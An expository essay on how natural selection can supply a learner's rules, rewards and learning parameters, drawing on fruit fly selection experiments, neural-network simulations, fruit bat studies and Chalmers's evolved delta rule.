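# How evolution can supply learning rules and goals, and how data and learning parameters shape what a learner can do

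## What is inherited, what is learned, and how the two processes fit together

Natural selection and learning both fit animals to their surroundings. Natural selection changes a population over generations, because individuals with certain inherited traits leave more offspring. Learning changes an individual during its lifetime, as experience alters the connections in its nervous system. The capacity to learn is itself inherited, so selection can act on how quickly an animal learns, what it finds rewarding and which events it notices.

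Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, a review of such simulations, distinguish selection from learning by time scale. Selection can follow changes that span many generations, such as a gradual shift in the look of a bird species' food, while learning copes with changes too fast for selection to follow. The two processes also draw on different amounts of information. Selection works from one number per individual, the count of its offspring. A learning animal receives sensory input at every moment of its life, but almost none of that input indicates directly whether the animal is on course to reproduce.

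For example, a small fruit-eating animal might be born liking sweet tastes but not knowing which fruits in its forest are sweet. It tries fruits, learns which ones to look for, and breeds. Its young inherit the liking for sweet tastes but not the knowledge of which fruits are sweet.

### Learned changes stay with the learner

Nolfi and Floreano describe a simulation in which Nolfi and colleagues used this arrangement. One hundred simulated animals searched a grid for food, each controlled by a small neural network, a set of simple units whose connections have numerical strengths, or weights. During life, each network adjusted some of its weights as it learned to predict what its sensors would register after its next move. The program then ranked the animals by how much food they had eaten and made five copies of each of the top 20. The copies received the weights their parent had started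 life with, without any changes from learning. The program then slightly altered five of these inherited weights, chosen at random.

Each animal therefore had inherited weights and a working copy of them, and learning changed only the copy. Learning could still affect the next generation by changing which animals reached the top 20. This allows the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a behaviour changes selection so that the behaviour can become more innate.

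In most of biology, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. The nineteenth-century German biologist August Weismann argued that only the cells that produce eggs and sperm pass on hereditary material, so changes elsewhere in the body, including the brain, end with the individual. Biologists still argue over how strict this barrier is, and one of the disputed cases involves learning. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is at first attracted to a bacterium that makes it ill, but learns to avoid it after exposure. In 2019, Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported that descendants of trained worms avoided the bacterium for up to four generations without having encountered it.

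Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, found the avoidance in trained worms and their offspring but could not reliably find it in the second generation of descendants. Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, did find it there. MacNeil (2025), in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, describes a difference in method that may explain the conflict. Murphy's group and Akinosho and colleagues used a chemical that immobilises each worm where it first arrives. Hunter's group cooled the plates at the end of the test, which left untrained worms time to touch the bacterium, learn from it and leave. But Hunter's group also ran a few tests with the chemical and still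 saw no effect in the second generation.

The evidence now favours inheritance for two generations, but the claim of four still lacks independent support. Even if the full claim is right, it covers only avoidance of one bacterium, which is triggered by a small RNA molecule that the bacterium makes and fades within a few generations. It gives no reason to think that animals can pass on learned connection strengths in general.

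### A notation for genotype, lifetime and fitness

The inherited parts of a learner fit into one list:

*g* = (*w*₀, *L*, *θ*, *r*, *m*)

Here *g* is the genotype and *w*₀ the starting weights, which can bias the learner toward some conclusions before any experience. *L* is the learning rule, which specifies how experience changes the learner's internal values. *θ* stands for the learning parameters, the numbers that control how the rule works, such as the learning rate *α*, which sets how much a single experience changes the learner. The reward function *r* turns events into a signal of good or bad. The data-acquisition mechanism *m* consists of the senses, attention and motivation that determine which parts of the environment reach the learning rule.

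Genes influence how a nervous system grows, but no gene stores a connection weight. The list summarises what a newborn has as a result of that growth.

Now place an individual with genotype *g* in an environment *E*. Its life produces a history *h*, the full record of what it sensed and did. Chance enters too, so the same genotype in the same environment can produce different histories. A function *F*(*h*) gives the number of offspring that results from a history, or whatever a simulation counts instead, such as food eaten. The fitness of the genotype is the average of *F*(*h*) over the environments it may meet and over chance:

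fitness(*g*) = average of *F*(*h*), with *E* drawn from the range of environments and *h* from the life of *g* in *E*

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues use a narrower version of this scheme, in which only the reward function varies. They describe two nested searches. The outer search looks for a reward function that gives high fitness across many environments. In the inner search, which takes place within each life, the learner looks for good behaviour in its own environment. They expect the outer search to pick up what all the environments have in common and the inner search to pick up what is peculiar to one. For the forager, sugar is worth eating in every forest, but the location of the sweet fruit differs from one forest to the next. The best reward function need not be a copy of fitness itself.

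### Prediction error and the simplest learning rule

Many learning rules start from prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, trace the idea to conditioning experiments in which animals learned about a stimulus according to how well it predicted what followed, rather than just because the two occurred together. Engineers knew the resulting formula as Widrow and Hoff's delta rule, and psychologists adopted a version of it in 1972 as the Rescorla-Wagner model.

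Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if cue *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that cue. The learner's prediction is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. The prediction error *δ* is the reward received minus this prediction. Each weight then changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *α* × *δ* × *x*ᵢ

or, in words, learning rate times error times input.

Suppose the forager attends to two cues, redness and softness. It inherits a weight of 0.2 on redness, a weight of 0 on softness and a learning rate of 0.25. It bites into a soft red fruit, which is sweet and gives a reward of 1. It had predicted 0.2, so the error is 0.8. Both cues were present, each with an input of 1, so each weight rises by 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. The weights are now 0.4 for redness and 0.2 for softness, and the forager would predict 0.6 for another soft red fruit. The next fruit is red but hard, and it isn't sweet. The forager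 predicted 0.4 and received 0, so the weight on redness falls by 0.1 to 0.3. The weight on softness stays at 0.2 because its input was 0, so the forager has begun to distinguish the cue that misled it from the one that hasn't.

The rule is a simplification even for laboratory animals. In *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, Gershman (2025) examines how it handles Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal, such as a tone, that precedes food. If experimenters also deliver food between the tones, animals respond less to the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner model misses this effect because its total prediction during the tone stays the same. Longer gaps between trials strengthen responding in animals but barely change the model's learning curve. Gershman keeps a learning rule very close to the one above but changes how predictions produce behaviour: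 the animal responds when the tone raises the expected rate of food above the background rate. On this account, the error-correcting update is a good description of what animals learn, but its predictions don't translate directly into behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning, primary reward and secondary reward

The forager must act on its predictions of sweetness to get food. In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, with no teacher to point out the correct action. The reward is a single number at each moment. Singh and colleagues stress that in an animal, this number is a signal inside the nervous system. Sugar is an object in the world that becomes rewarding only because something in the animal responds to it in a certain way.

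Primary reward is an inherited signal that makes certain states or events reinforcing without previous learning. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that such a signal must exist. Learning improves behaviour only if something evaluates the results. If the animal had learned that evaluation, another evaluation must have guided that learning, and so on without end, so at least one evaluation must be innate. The innate evaluation may still be inaccurate, because pleasure differs from reproductive benefit and selection has to align the two.

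Sweetness is a good candidate for a primary reward. Most newborn mammals, including humans, respond to sweet tastes with sucking and positive facial expressions, according to Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. They also review earlier family and twin studies, which attributed about 41–49% of the variation in adults' liking for a strong sugar solution to genetic differences, and 27% for a weaker one. Those percentages describe differences between people, so they don't explain why nearly all infants like sugar. But the trait still seems to vary genetically, and selection needs such variation to act.

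The evolution of the ability to taste sugar can also be traced. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and one gene for their sweet receptor no longer functions, a loss that *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* links to a diet of meat. Birds lack the same gene, yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar. *A Matter of Taste* describes how mutations made the hummingbirds' savoury taste receptor respond to sugar, and reports that these mutations show signs of positive selection. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* uses reconstructed ancestral receptors to date the change to at least 22 million years ago. Strictly, these genes belong to *m*, since they determine whether an animal can detect sugar. Whether it also likes sugar depends on *r*, for which the evidence from newborns is more direct.

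Secondary reward is a signal that has become reinforcing because it came to predict primary reward. A common algorithm called Q-learning, which Singh and colleagues use in their simulations, shows how this can happen. The learner keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation, and corrects it by

Δ*Q* = *α* × (*r* + *γ* × best *Q* in the next situation − *Q*)

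where *r* is the reward received at that moment and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later reward count for less. This is the error-correcting update again, except that the target now includes the learner's own estimate of what comes next. Say the forager climbs a tree and finds a soft red fruit, which it now values at 0.5. The climb itself brought no reward, and its old estimate was 0. With *γ* at 0.9, the estimate for climbing that tree rises by 0.25 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0), or about 0.11. The fruit has begun to reward the climb before the animal tastes anything.

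Experimenters can tell primary and secondary rewards apart because a secondary reward must first be paired with a primary one, and it stops being rewarding if the pairing stops. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration is rewarding by inheritance, just as food is. Children explore very soon after birth, and the chance to explore stays rewarding for animals without any further pairing with food. This evidence counts against psychologists' earlier attempts to explain curiosity as a secondary reward derived from hunger and similar needs.

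### Which parts selection set and which parts experience set

The forager could inherit a rule for recognizing sweet fruit, but the rule would help only where its cue tracks sugar. Poirier, Luzardo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Fruit Traits Correlate Reliably With Sugar Content*, followed bananas, mangoes and black currants as they ripened. Bananas, and less clearly mangoes, became redder and more odorous as they grew sweeter, while black currants became less red and less odorous. An inherited rule that red, strong-smelling fruit is sweet would therefore help an animal choosing among bananas but mislead it among black currants. All three fruits softened as they sweetened, so softness is a better candidate for an inherited cue, although three cultivated species are weak evidence for a general rule.

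The garden warbler, a small migratory songbird, offers a real-world parallel. In *Long-term effects of previous experience determine nutrient discrimination abilities in birds* (2008), Schaefer, Spitzer and Bairlein offered birds red and orange cubes of equal sugar content. Fourteen of the birds had grown up in captivity on brown and beige food, and five came from the wild. Both groups ate more red cubes, which points to an innate preference. The researchers then made one colour sweeter and later reversed this. The wild-caught birds shifted to the sweeter cubes more readily than the captive-raised birds and took in more sugar.

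For the imagined forager the division comes out as follows.

| Part | In the forager | What set it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights *w*₀ | 0.2 on red, 0 on soft | Selection |
| Learning rule *L* | Error-correcting update | Selection |
| Learning parameters *θ* | Learning rate of 0.25, *γ* of 0.9 | Selection |
| Reward function *r* | Sweetness counts as 1 | Selection |
| Data-acquisition mechanism *m* | Colour vision, touch, hunger | Selection |
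| Current weights | 0.3 on red, 0.2 on soft | Experience, from the inherited start |
| Secondary reward | Value of climbing a certain tree | Experience |

In real animals, what is inherited and what is learned are harder to separate. All the warblers had eaten the same food for seven months before the tests, and the cubes were new to all of them, so the wild-caught birds had no prior knowledge of the cubes. They seem to have acquired a better way of learning in the wild. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that these birds may have discounted old information faster, which would mean that experience had altered a learning parameter. There were only five wild birds, and the researchers could not rule out that the captive diet lacked some nutrient. Still, the result is a reason not to treat *θ* as fixed at birth, since a genotype may supply only its starting value.

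### Two questions

To produce the inherited parts of a learner, selection would have to find a workable learning rule, reward function and set of parameters using only counts of offspring. An early simulation gave some evidence that it can. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) found that evolution and learning together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the run. Their simulated animals inherited an action network, which chose what to do, and an evaluation network, which scored situations as good or bad and so directed the action network's learning. Batali and Grundy point out that the task was easier than nature's in one respect, because the evaluation network received the animal's health and energy as direct inputs, and those two quantities decided which animals died and which reproduced.

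The other question is how much the outcome depends, for a given genotype, on the match between its learning parameters and the data it receives. With a learning rate of 0.25, each soft red fruit of the same sweetness halves the forager's error, because two weights change at once. This fast learning helps in a forest where all soft red fruits are equally sweet. If sweetness varies randomly from fruit to fruit, the same rate makes the forager's expectations fluctuate with each fruit it eats.

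## When selection favours learning, and how fast and how long an animal should learn

Learning burdens an animal before it brings any benefit. The most obvious burden is inexperience. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently, and some fledgling birds die because they are still poor at gathering food (Mery, 2003, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*). Nervous tissue also uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and in infants the share can reach 50% (Kawecki, *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*).

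The imagined forager wastes bites while it learns which fruit is sweet. If red fruit has been sweet in its forest for thousands of generations, an animal born with a strong preference for red eats just as well without wasting any, so selection should remove the learning. Selection should also disfavour learning if sweetness moves from one kind of fruit to another every few hours, because the forager then wastes bites learning something that is no longer true by the time it can use it.

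### Two kinds of predictability

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that most theorists agree the evolution of learning depends on how predictable the environment is and how quickly it changes. They add that "change" means different things in different models. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens removed one source of confusion by separating predictability between generations from predictability within a lifetime. An inherited preference works if the offspring's world resembles their parents', whereas learning works if the world an animal meets early in life resembles the one it meets later.

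Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, expressed the conditions that favour learning as two quantities an experimenter can control: the fixity of the best action and the reliability of experience. To see how they combine, suppose that at each meal either the red or the yellow fruit is sweet. Let *p* be the share of meals, counted over many generations, at which the red one is sweet. A learner samples both kinds when young and from then on eats whichever it found sweet. Let *q* be the share of its later meals at which that choice is right. A sweet meal is worth 1, a sour one 0, and learning subtracts 0.1 per meal. An animal born preferring red then gets *p* on average and the learner gets *q* − 0.1, so selection favours learning only if *q* − 0.1 is greater than *p*.

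| Fixity of the best action, *p* | Reliability of experience, *q* | Inherited preference earns | Learner earns | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Inherited preference |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Learning |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Inherited preference |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Not learning |

With *p* at 0.5, an inherited preference for red is no better than a guess. Even then, the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks only if early experience is a good guide to the rest of life. A changing environment therefore does not always favour learning. The example is simplified in that its learner ignores everything it might have inherited, whereas the forager with a starting weight of 0.2 on redness begins with a bias and corrects it.

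### Selecting fruit flies for learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created conditions that should favour learning in *Drosophila melanogaster*, because the right choice changed every generation but stayed the same throughout a day of egg-laying. They started from 2,000 flies caught in Basel and kept eight selected populations and eight controls. Mery's thesis describes the procedure. In each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two egg-laying dishes, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the dishes also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The experimenters then replaced both dishes with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later.

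The next generation came from 250 eggs laid during the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. A fixed preference for orange would therefore help a fly in an odd-numbered generation but harm any offspring that inherited it. Control flies went through the same routine without the bitter quinine, so they had nothing to learn from.

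Earlier breeding experiments had scored animals on a learning test and allowed only the best to breed, which favours better learning even if it harms the animal in other ways. Mery and Kawecki instead made a fly's contribution to the next generation depend on the eggs it laid. A fly could contribute more by remembering which fruit had been bitter or by laying more eggs, so selection would have worked against better learning if it had reduced egg-laying enough.

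At first, quinine had no measurable effect on where flies laid their eggs in later periods. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently laid a larger share of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. Without quinine, their preference matched the controls' at generations 23 and 46, so they had not evolved a new innate taste. They also learned to avoid apple or tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, learning gave them a reproductive advantage of 15%.

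In further tests, one 45-minute session with a bitter fruit was enough to make the selected flies avoid it, while the controls needed three to five. After seven sessions the two groups did equally well. The selected flies also forgot more slowly. After five sessions, they still avoided the fruit three hours later, while the controls stopped avoiding it within two hours. In the notation of the previous section, selection had altered *θ* by raising the learning rate and lowering the rate of forgetting. The selected flies' aversion to quinine and their response to weak fruit juice had not changed, which suggests that *r* and *m* had changed little.

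Kawecki reports that the improvement extended beyond fruit. The selected flies were also better at associating an odour with being shaken, and they remembered the association better a day later. But selection on learning doesn't always succeed. When Kolss and Kawecki tried to breed flies directly for avoiding an odour paired with shaking, the populations did not respond to selection.

### What better learning cost the flies

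If a few dozen generations of selection can improve learning this much, wild flies presumably already had the necessary genetic variation, and something must have kept natural selection from improving their learning in the same way. Kawecki suggests that the disadvantages were too great. Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from each population alongside larvae of a white-eyed strain, with too little food for all of them. Larvae from the control populations made up about 80% of the survivors, compared with about 55% for larvae from the selected populations. The larvae had not yet learned anything, so the disadvantage came from having the capacity to learn rather than from using it. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation.

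The selected flies also had shorter lives than control flies of the same sex, by 15% for females and 10% for males. The trade-off works in the other direction too, as Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity*. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Kawecki considers the disadvantage in larval competition more important than the shorter lifespan, because wild flies rarely reach old age. Using the ability also has a drawback. In another experiment by Mery, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies that had nothing to learn.

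On other measures, the selected populations did no worse than controls. Their young flies were as fertile in good conditions, reached the same size and developed at the same speed. Learning also seems to help flies outside small laboratory cages. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, flies released in a greenhouse preferred the odour of whichever fruit had previously been palatable, and the effect was about as large as in the laboratory egg-laying test. A balance between the benefits and disadvantages of learning is therefore a reasonable explanation for why wild flies learn only modestly, though nobody has measured both in nature.

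### Testing the theory directly

One of Mery's results seems to contradict the theory. In some populations, the same fruit was the right choice in every generation, and the other fruit was always the bitter one during training. An inherited preference should have been enough, yet these flies also evolved better learning. A likely reason is that their inherited preference was still weak. Before selection, flies given a plain choice laid only about 57% of their eggs on orange, so learning could still improve their choices. A constant environment removes the advantage of learning only after selection has produced a reliable inherited preference.

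Dunlap and Stephens used a version of the same egg-laying test to vary both quantities in the theory, how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, describes an experiment of this design that ran for 30 generations. Whether flies evolved to learn or not to learn depended on the interaction between the two quantities, and neither alone was enough to predict the outcome. This is the best direct evidence for Stephens's argument, because the experimenters set the pattern of change themselves instead of guessing at a species' past. A second experiment applied the same reasoning to prepared learning, an inherited readiness to learn some associations faster than others.

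Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the evolved populations of these flies died out when the pandemic closed the building. Any group doing follow-up work would have to repeat the selection from the beginning.

### A simulation in which the amount of learning evolves

In the fly experiments, the experimenters decided how long each training period lasted. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, let it evolve. Their simulated population had 1,000 animals, each of which lived for 500 time steps. Each food item gave off a cue, such as a colour, with a value between −1 and 1. The two ends of this range joined to form a circle. One cue marked the best food, and quality fell away on both sides of it in a bell curve:

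*Q*(*C*) = exp(−½ × ((*C* − *P*) / *σ*)²)

Here *C* is the cue, *P* is the position of the peak and *σ* is the spread, normally 0.25. Food had a quality of 1 at the peak, 0.61 at a distance of 0.25 and 0.14 at a distance of 0.5. The peak stayed in place within each generation but could move every 1, 10 or 100 generations, by an average distance of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4.

Each animal predicted food quality with a network of 10 nodes. One node took in the cue, two layers of four nodes processed it, and a final node gave the prediction. The animal inherited the network's 24 connection weights and 9 baseline activity levels, 33 values in all. Two more genes set the learning rate and the number of learning episodes. In each episode, the animal met a food item with a random cue, predicted its quality, found out the true quality and corrected the four weights leading into the final node. It used the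 same error-driven update as the forager, except that each input was a node's activity, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if an animal with a learning rate of 0.5 predicted 0.2 for a food of quality 1, it would add 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.24, to the weight from a node with an activity of 0.6. Learning did not change the other 29 inherited values.

When its learning episodes were over, the animal began to eat. At every remaining step it met five food items and ate the one with the highest predicted quality. The more energy it collected, the more offspring it had on average. Offspring inherited the weights their parent was born with, and each gene had a 1% chance of mutating.

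Learning took up time that the animal could have spent eating. If *T* is the lifespan, *n* the number of learning episodes and *e*(*n*) the average quality of a meal after *n* episodes, then

lifetime energy = (*T* − *n*) × *e*(*n*)

An animal gives up one meal for each additional learning episode. After *n* episodes in a life of *T* steps, another is worthwhile only if it improves the average remaining meal by more than about 1/(*T* − *n*). That threshold is about 0.2% for an animal that lives 500 steps and has already had 17 episodes, and 2% at the start of a 50-step life. The animal also learns less from each episode than from the one before, so at some point it should stop learning and eat.

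### How much learning evolved

Kozielska and Weissing first ran simulations with a fixed number of episodes. They measured performance as the quality of the food an animal chose divided by the quality of the best item available. Choosing at random gives about 0.41. When the peak moved by 0.4 every generation, animals that could not learn did no better than chance, because selection could not keep up with the change. When the peak moved by only 0.1 every 100 generations, animals that could not learn chose almost as well as those that could, and they collected more energy because they spent their whole lives eating. With larger shifts every 10 generations, the performance of populations without learning dropped after each shift and recovered as better-adapted networks spread.

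They then let the number of episodes evolve. When the world changed every generation, the number settled at a median of around 17, or about 3% of a 500-step life. When changes were small and rare, the number fell towards zero and the population lost the ability to learn. The learning rate was close to 0.5 in every simulation in which learning persisted. Once a population had stopped learning, selection no longer acted on the learning rate, so it drifted, in some runs to above 3.

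The conditions that determined whether learning survived had almost no effect on the kind of learning that evolved. Animals whose world changed a little every 10 generations learned for about as long, and at about the same rate, as animals whose world changed a lot every generation. Kozielska and Weissing knew of no earlier report of this, and the few previous models had linked the best learning parameters to the frequency of change. Their explanation is that once learning works well, the inherited predictions stop tracking the environment. Each animal finds the peak for itself, so it doesn't matter how far the peak has moved since its parents' time.

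Two simplifying assumptions probably contribute to this result. The peak never moves during an animal's life, so old information never goes out of date. The animal also receives the exact quality of each item, so it doesn't need to average over misleading samples. A learning rate normally has to balance the risk of outdated information against the risk of misleading samples, but this simulation has neither. The result therefore applies to change between generations and gives no reason to expect the same insensitivity to change within a lifetime.

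Animals that lived for only 50 steps were less likely to evolve learning, particularly where selection alone could keep up with changes in the environment. Those that did evolve it spent fewer episodes learning than long-lived animals did, but a larger share of their lives, and they chose less well afterwards. Their learning rate was at most slightly higher. Kozielska and Weissing cite two other models with different results for lifespan. In the model by Eliassen and colleagues, animals with short expected lives should invest less in learning, whereas in the one by Liedtke and Fromhage, investment should be highest for short and intermediate lives. Liedtke and Fromhage assumed that learning reduces the time needed to handle each food item, so the effect of lifespan seems to depend on how learning benefits the animal.

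Learning evolved less easily when good food was confined to a narrow range of cues (a *σ* of 0.1) than at the usual spread (0.25), even though a wrong choice does more harm when the range is narrow. The young animal samples cues at random, and with the narrow curve four out of five items have a quality below 0.14, compared with half of them at the usual spread. Because these items are all nearly worthless, they hardly indicate where the peak is. Where learning did survive, it took more episodes and a lower learning rate, and performance was still worse. Animals that could choose their own samples, unlike these, might do better.

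### The start-up problem

Learning almost failed to evolve in these simulations because every simulation began with random networks, a cause unrelated to the environment. The four adjustable weights can only combine what the inner nodes give them, and in a random network of this size the inner nodes seldom respond to cues in a useful way. Animals then lose meals by learning and gain nothing in return, so selection reduces the number of learning episodes. With hardly any episodes left, animals whose networks would be good at learning gain no advantage from it, so such networks are unlikely to evolve.

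Kozielska and Weissing avoided this problem by giving every animal 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations. No animal could gain by learning less, so selection could improve the networks and the learning rate. The number of episodes then began to mutate, and the simulation ran for another 50,000 generations. It therefore shows when selection keeps learning and adjusts it, but not how learning begins. The fly experiments don't show how learning begins either, because even the control flies learned if they had enough training, so selection was improving an ability that already existed.

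The problem may be less severe in nature than in the simulation. Kozielska and Weissing note that in much larger networks, learning can work well even if the inner connections are random, provided that there are enough of them. Using a network of only 10 nodes may therefore have made it harder for learning to get started. An animal that learned from food it was eating anyway would also lose no meals, so selection would be less likely to eliminate learning before it became useful. In some of their runs, learning disappeared and later evolved again, but this is only weak evidence that learning can overcome the problem, because selection had already shaped those networks for learning over thousands of generations.

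Kozielska and Weissing also supplied the error-correcting rule, chose which four weights it could change and placed all the learning at the start of life. They gave the animals the true quality of each food, so the animals did not have to evolve a way to judge it. Selection did shape the starting weights to suit the rule. In populations that evolved learning, the four adjustable weights started out weaker than in populations that did not, perhaps because a few corrections can reverse a weak weight more easily than a strong one.

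### Learning rates in fruit bats

If selection adjusts learning rates, animals should have rates that suit the changes they normally encounter. Naamani, Shahar and colleagues (2023), in *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics*, tested this with 25 Egyptian fruit bats, most of them caught in the wild. Each bat spent four nights alone in a tent with two feeders. One feeder gave mango juice on 80% of landings and the other on 20%. For 15 of the bats, the feeders swapped roles after two nights. For the other 10, they swapped every hour, so a bat made only about 13 landings between changes.

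The researchers estimated each bat's learning rate by fitting a reinforcement-learning model to its choices. They also simulated learners with different rates to find which rate would have brought the most reward.

| | Feeders exchanged after two nights | Feeders exchanged every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average learning rate of the bats | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Best learning rate in simulation | 0.4 | 1 |
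| Share of landings rewarded, bats | 61% | 44% |
| Share of landings rewarded, best simulated learner | 68% | 61% |

The bats that faced slower change did nearly as well as the best simulated learner, and the difference was not statistically significant. With hourly change, the best strategy was to rely entirely on the most recent landing. Bats facing hourly change should therefore have raised their learning rate, but their estimated rate was lower, and they did no better than chance. At first they tended to return to a feeder that had just rewarded them. This tendency weakened every night and had almost vanished by the fourth, as if they were giving up on learning.

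Naamani and colleagues point out that fruit trees offer food for days or weeks, so a wild fruit bat probably never meets a food source that empties and refills within two hours. Nectar-feeding bats, whose flowers do refill within hours, learn much faster. This adds to Stephens's argument, because it means the reliability of experience depends partly on how quickly an animal can use it. The hourly schedule was predictable enough for a fast learner to profit from it, and was too changeable only for an animal with the fruit bats' learning parameters.

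The estimates are rough. Individual bats differed so much that the standard deviation in each group was larger than the average. A simpler rule, in which the animal tends to stay after a reward and leave after a failure, fitted the choices about equally well but predicted the wrong success rates. The estimate of 0.14 is especially doubtful because a learning rate means little for an animal that chooses at random.

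The bats' learning rate of 0.22 also can't confirm or refute the 0.5 that evolved in Kozielska and Weissing's simulation, because the two rates are defined differently. A bat's learning rate is the fraction of the error that it corrects after one visit. In the simulated network, the correction is spread over four weights, and the fraction of the error that it removes also depends on how active the four nodes are. The simulated animals also learned the exact quality of every item, whereas even the better feeder gave a bat nothing on one landing in five, and unreliable rewards are a reason to learn more slowly.

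Naamani and colleagues could not determine whether the bats had inherited their expectations about the speed of change or acquired them in the wild. Flies, like the garden warblers, provide evidence that experience can alter a learning parameter. In *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, flies learned to avoid a bitter food. When the other food became the bitter one, they learned the new association faster than the first. A fixed learning rate would have produced the same speed both times. Learning sped up by a similar proportion in all the flies, so they may inherit a way of adjusting the learning rate as well as its starting value.

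## How selection can build a learning rule

Kozielska and Weissing gave their simulated animals a finished learning rule, and selection adjusted only how strongly and for how long they used it. Evolving the rule itself, the *L* in the genotype, is harder because the experimenter must choose how the genome encodes a rule, and that choice limits which rules can evolve.

### A learning rule in 35 bits

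Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved rules for very simple networks, in which two to seven inputs connected directly to one output. Each network had to learn which patterns of input should turn the output on. The change in a weight could depend on four quantities: the activity of the input (*a*), the activity of the output (*o*), the correct output (*t*), which a teacher supplied, and the current weight (*w*). Chalmers also allowed the six products of any two of these:

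Δ*w* = *k*₀ × (*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*)

The genome was a string of 35 bits that set the eleven values of *k*. Five bits set the overall scale *k*₀, with one bit for its sign and four for its size, which could be zero or a power of 2 from 1/256 to 64. Each of the other ten values took three bits, one for the sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Here is one possible genome:

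11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

In the first group, the leading 1 means "positive". The remaining 1011 is the binary number 11, which stands for a size of 2 to the power of 11 − 9, so *k*₀ is 4. The groups 010 and 110 make *k*₈ equal to −2 and *k*₉ equal to 2, and everything else is zero. The rule is therefore

Δ*w* = 4 × (−2*ao* + 2*at*) = 8 × *a* × (*t* − *o*)

This is the forager's delta rule, with a learning rate of 8 and the teacher's answer in place of the fruit's sweetness.

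To score a rule, the program created a network with random weights and ran it through a task's examples ten times, applying the rule after each example. It then converted the network's average error into a score, with 100% for a perfect network and 50% for guessing. The rule's fitness was its average score over 20 tasks, with a new network for each. In one task, the output had to show whether the fifth input was on, and in another it had to pick out a single pattern. Each population had 40 genomes, which were random at the start. The program copied fitter genomes more often, swapped stretches of bits between most of the copies, and gave each bit a 1% chance of flipping.

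Every rule in the first generation scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs scored 92.3% on average. Two of these rules were the delta rule, and two more were close variants. The delta rule appeared in about 20% of all runs with similar settings.

Selection found the delta rule considerably more often than chance would. About 23,000 of the 34 billion possible genomes, or one in 1.5 million, encode some version of the rule. A run tested at most 40,000 genomes, and that many random draws would include a delta rule only about 3% of the time. Still, the rule was not especially rare among the possible genomes.

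The two runs that found the delta rule ended with different learning rates. At a rate of 4 the rule scored 98.0%, but at a rate of 1 it scored only 89.6%, presumably because ten passes through the examples were too few for the slower learner. The highest score of all, 98.3%, went to a variant:

Δ*w* = 8 × (*a* − 0.5) × (*t* − *o*)

This rule also changes the weight of an absent cue, but in the opposite direction. If the forager used this rule, an unexpectedly sweet fruit that wasn't red would lower the weight on redness.

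### How many tasks make a rule general

A rule that scores well on the tasks it evolved with might be useless for others, so Chalmers tested the best rule from each run on ten new tasks. Rules that evolved with 20 tasks scored 91.9% on the new ones, almost the same as on the old. Rules that evolved with a single task scored 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones, barely better than guessing. Rules that evolved with between one and nine tasks transferred partially. With about ten tasks, the difference between scores on old and new tasks nearly disappeared.

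Selection for learning therefore doesn't automatically produce a general learning rule. With only one task, many ways of changing the weights happen to end near the right answer, and selection doesn't favor the ones that would also work on other tasks. Chalmers regards the result as closer to an innate ability that experience triggers than to learning.

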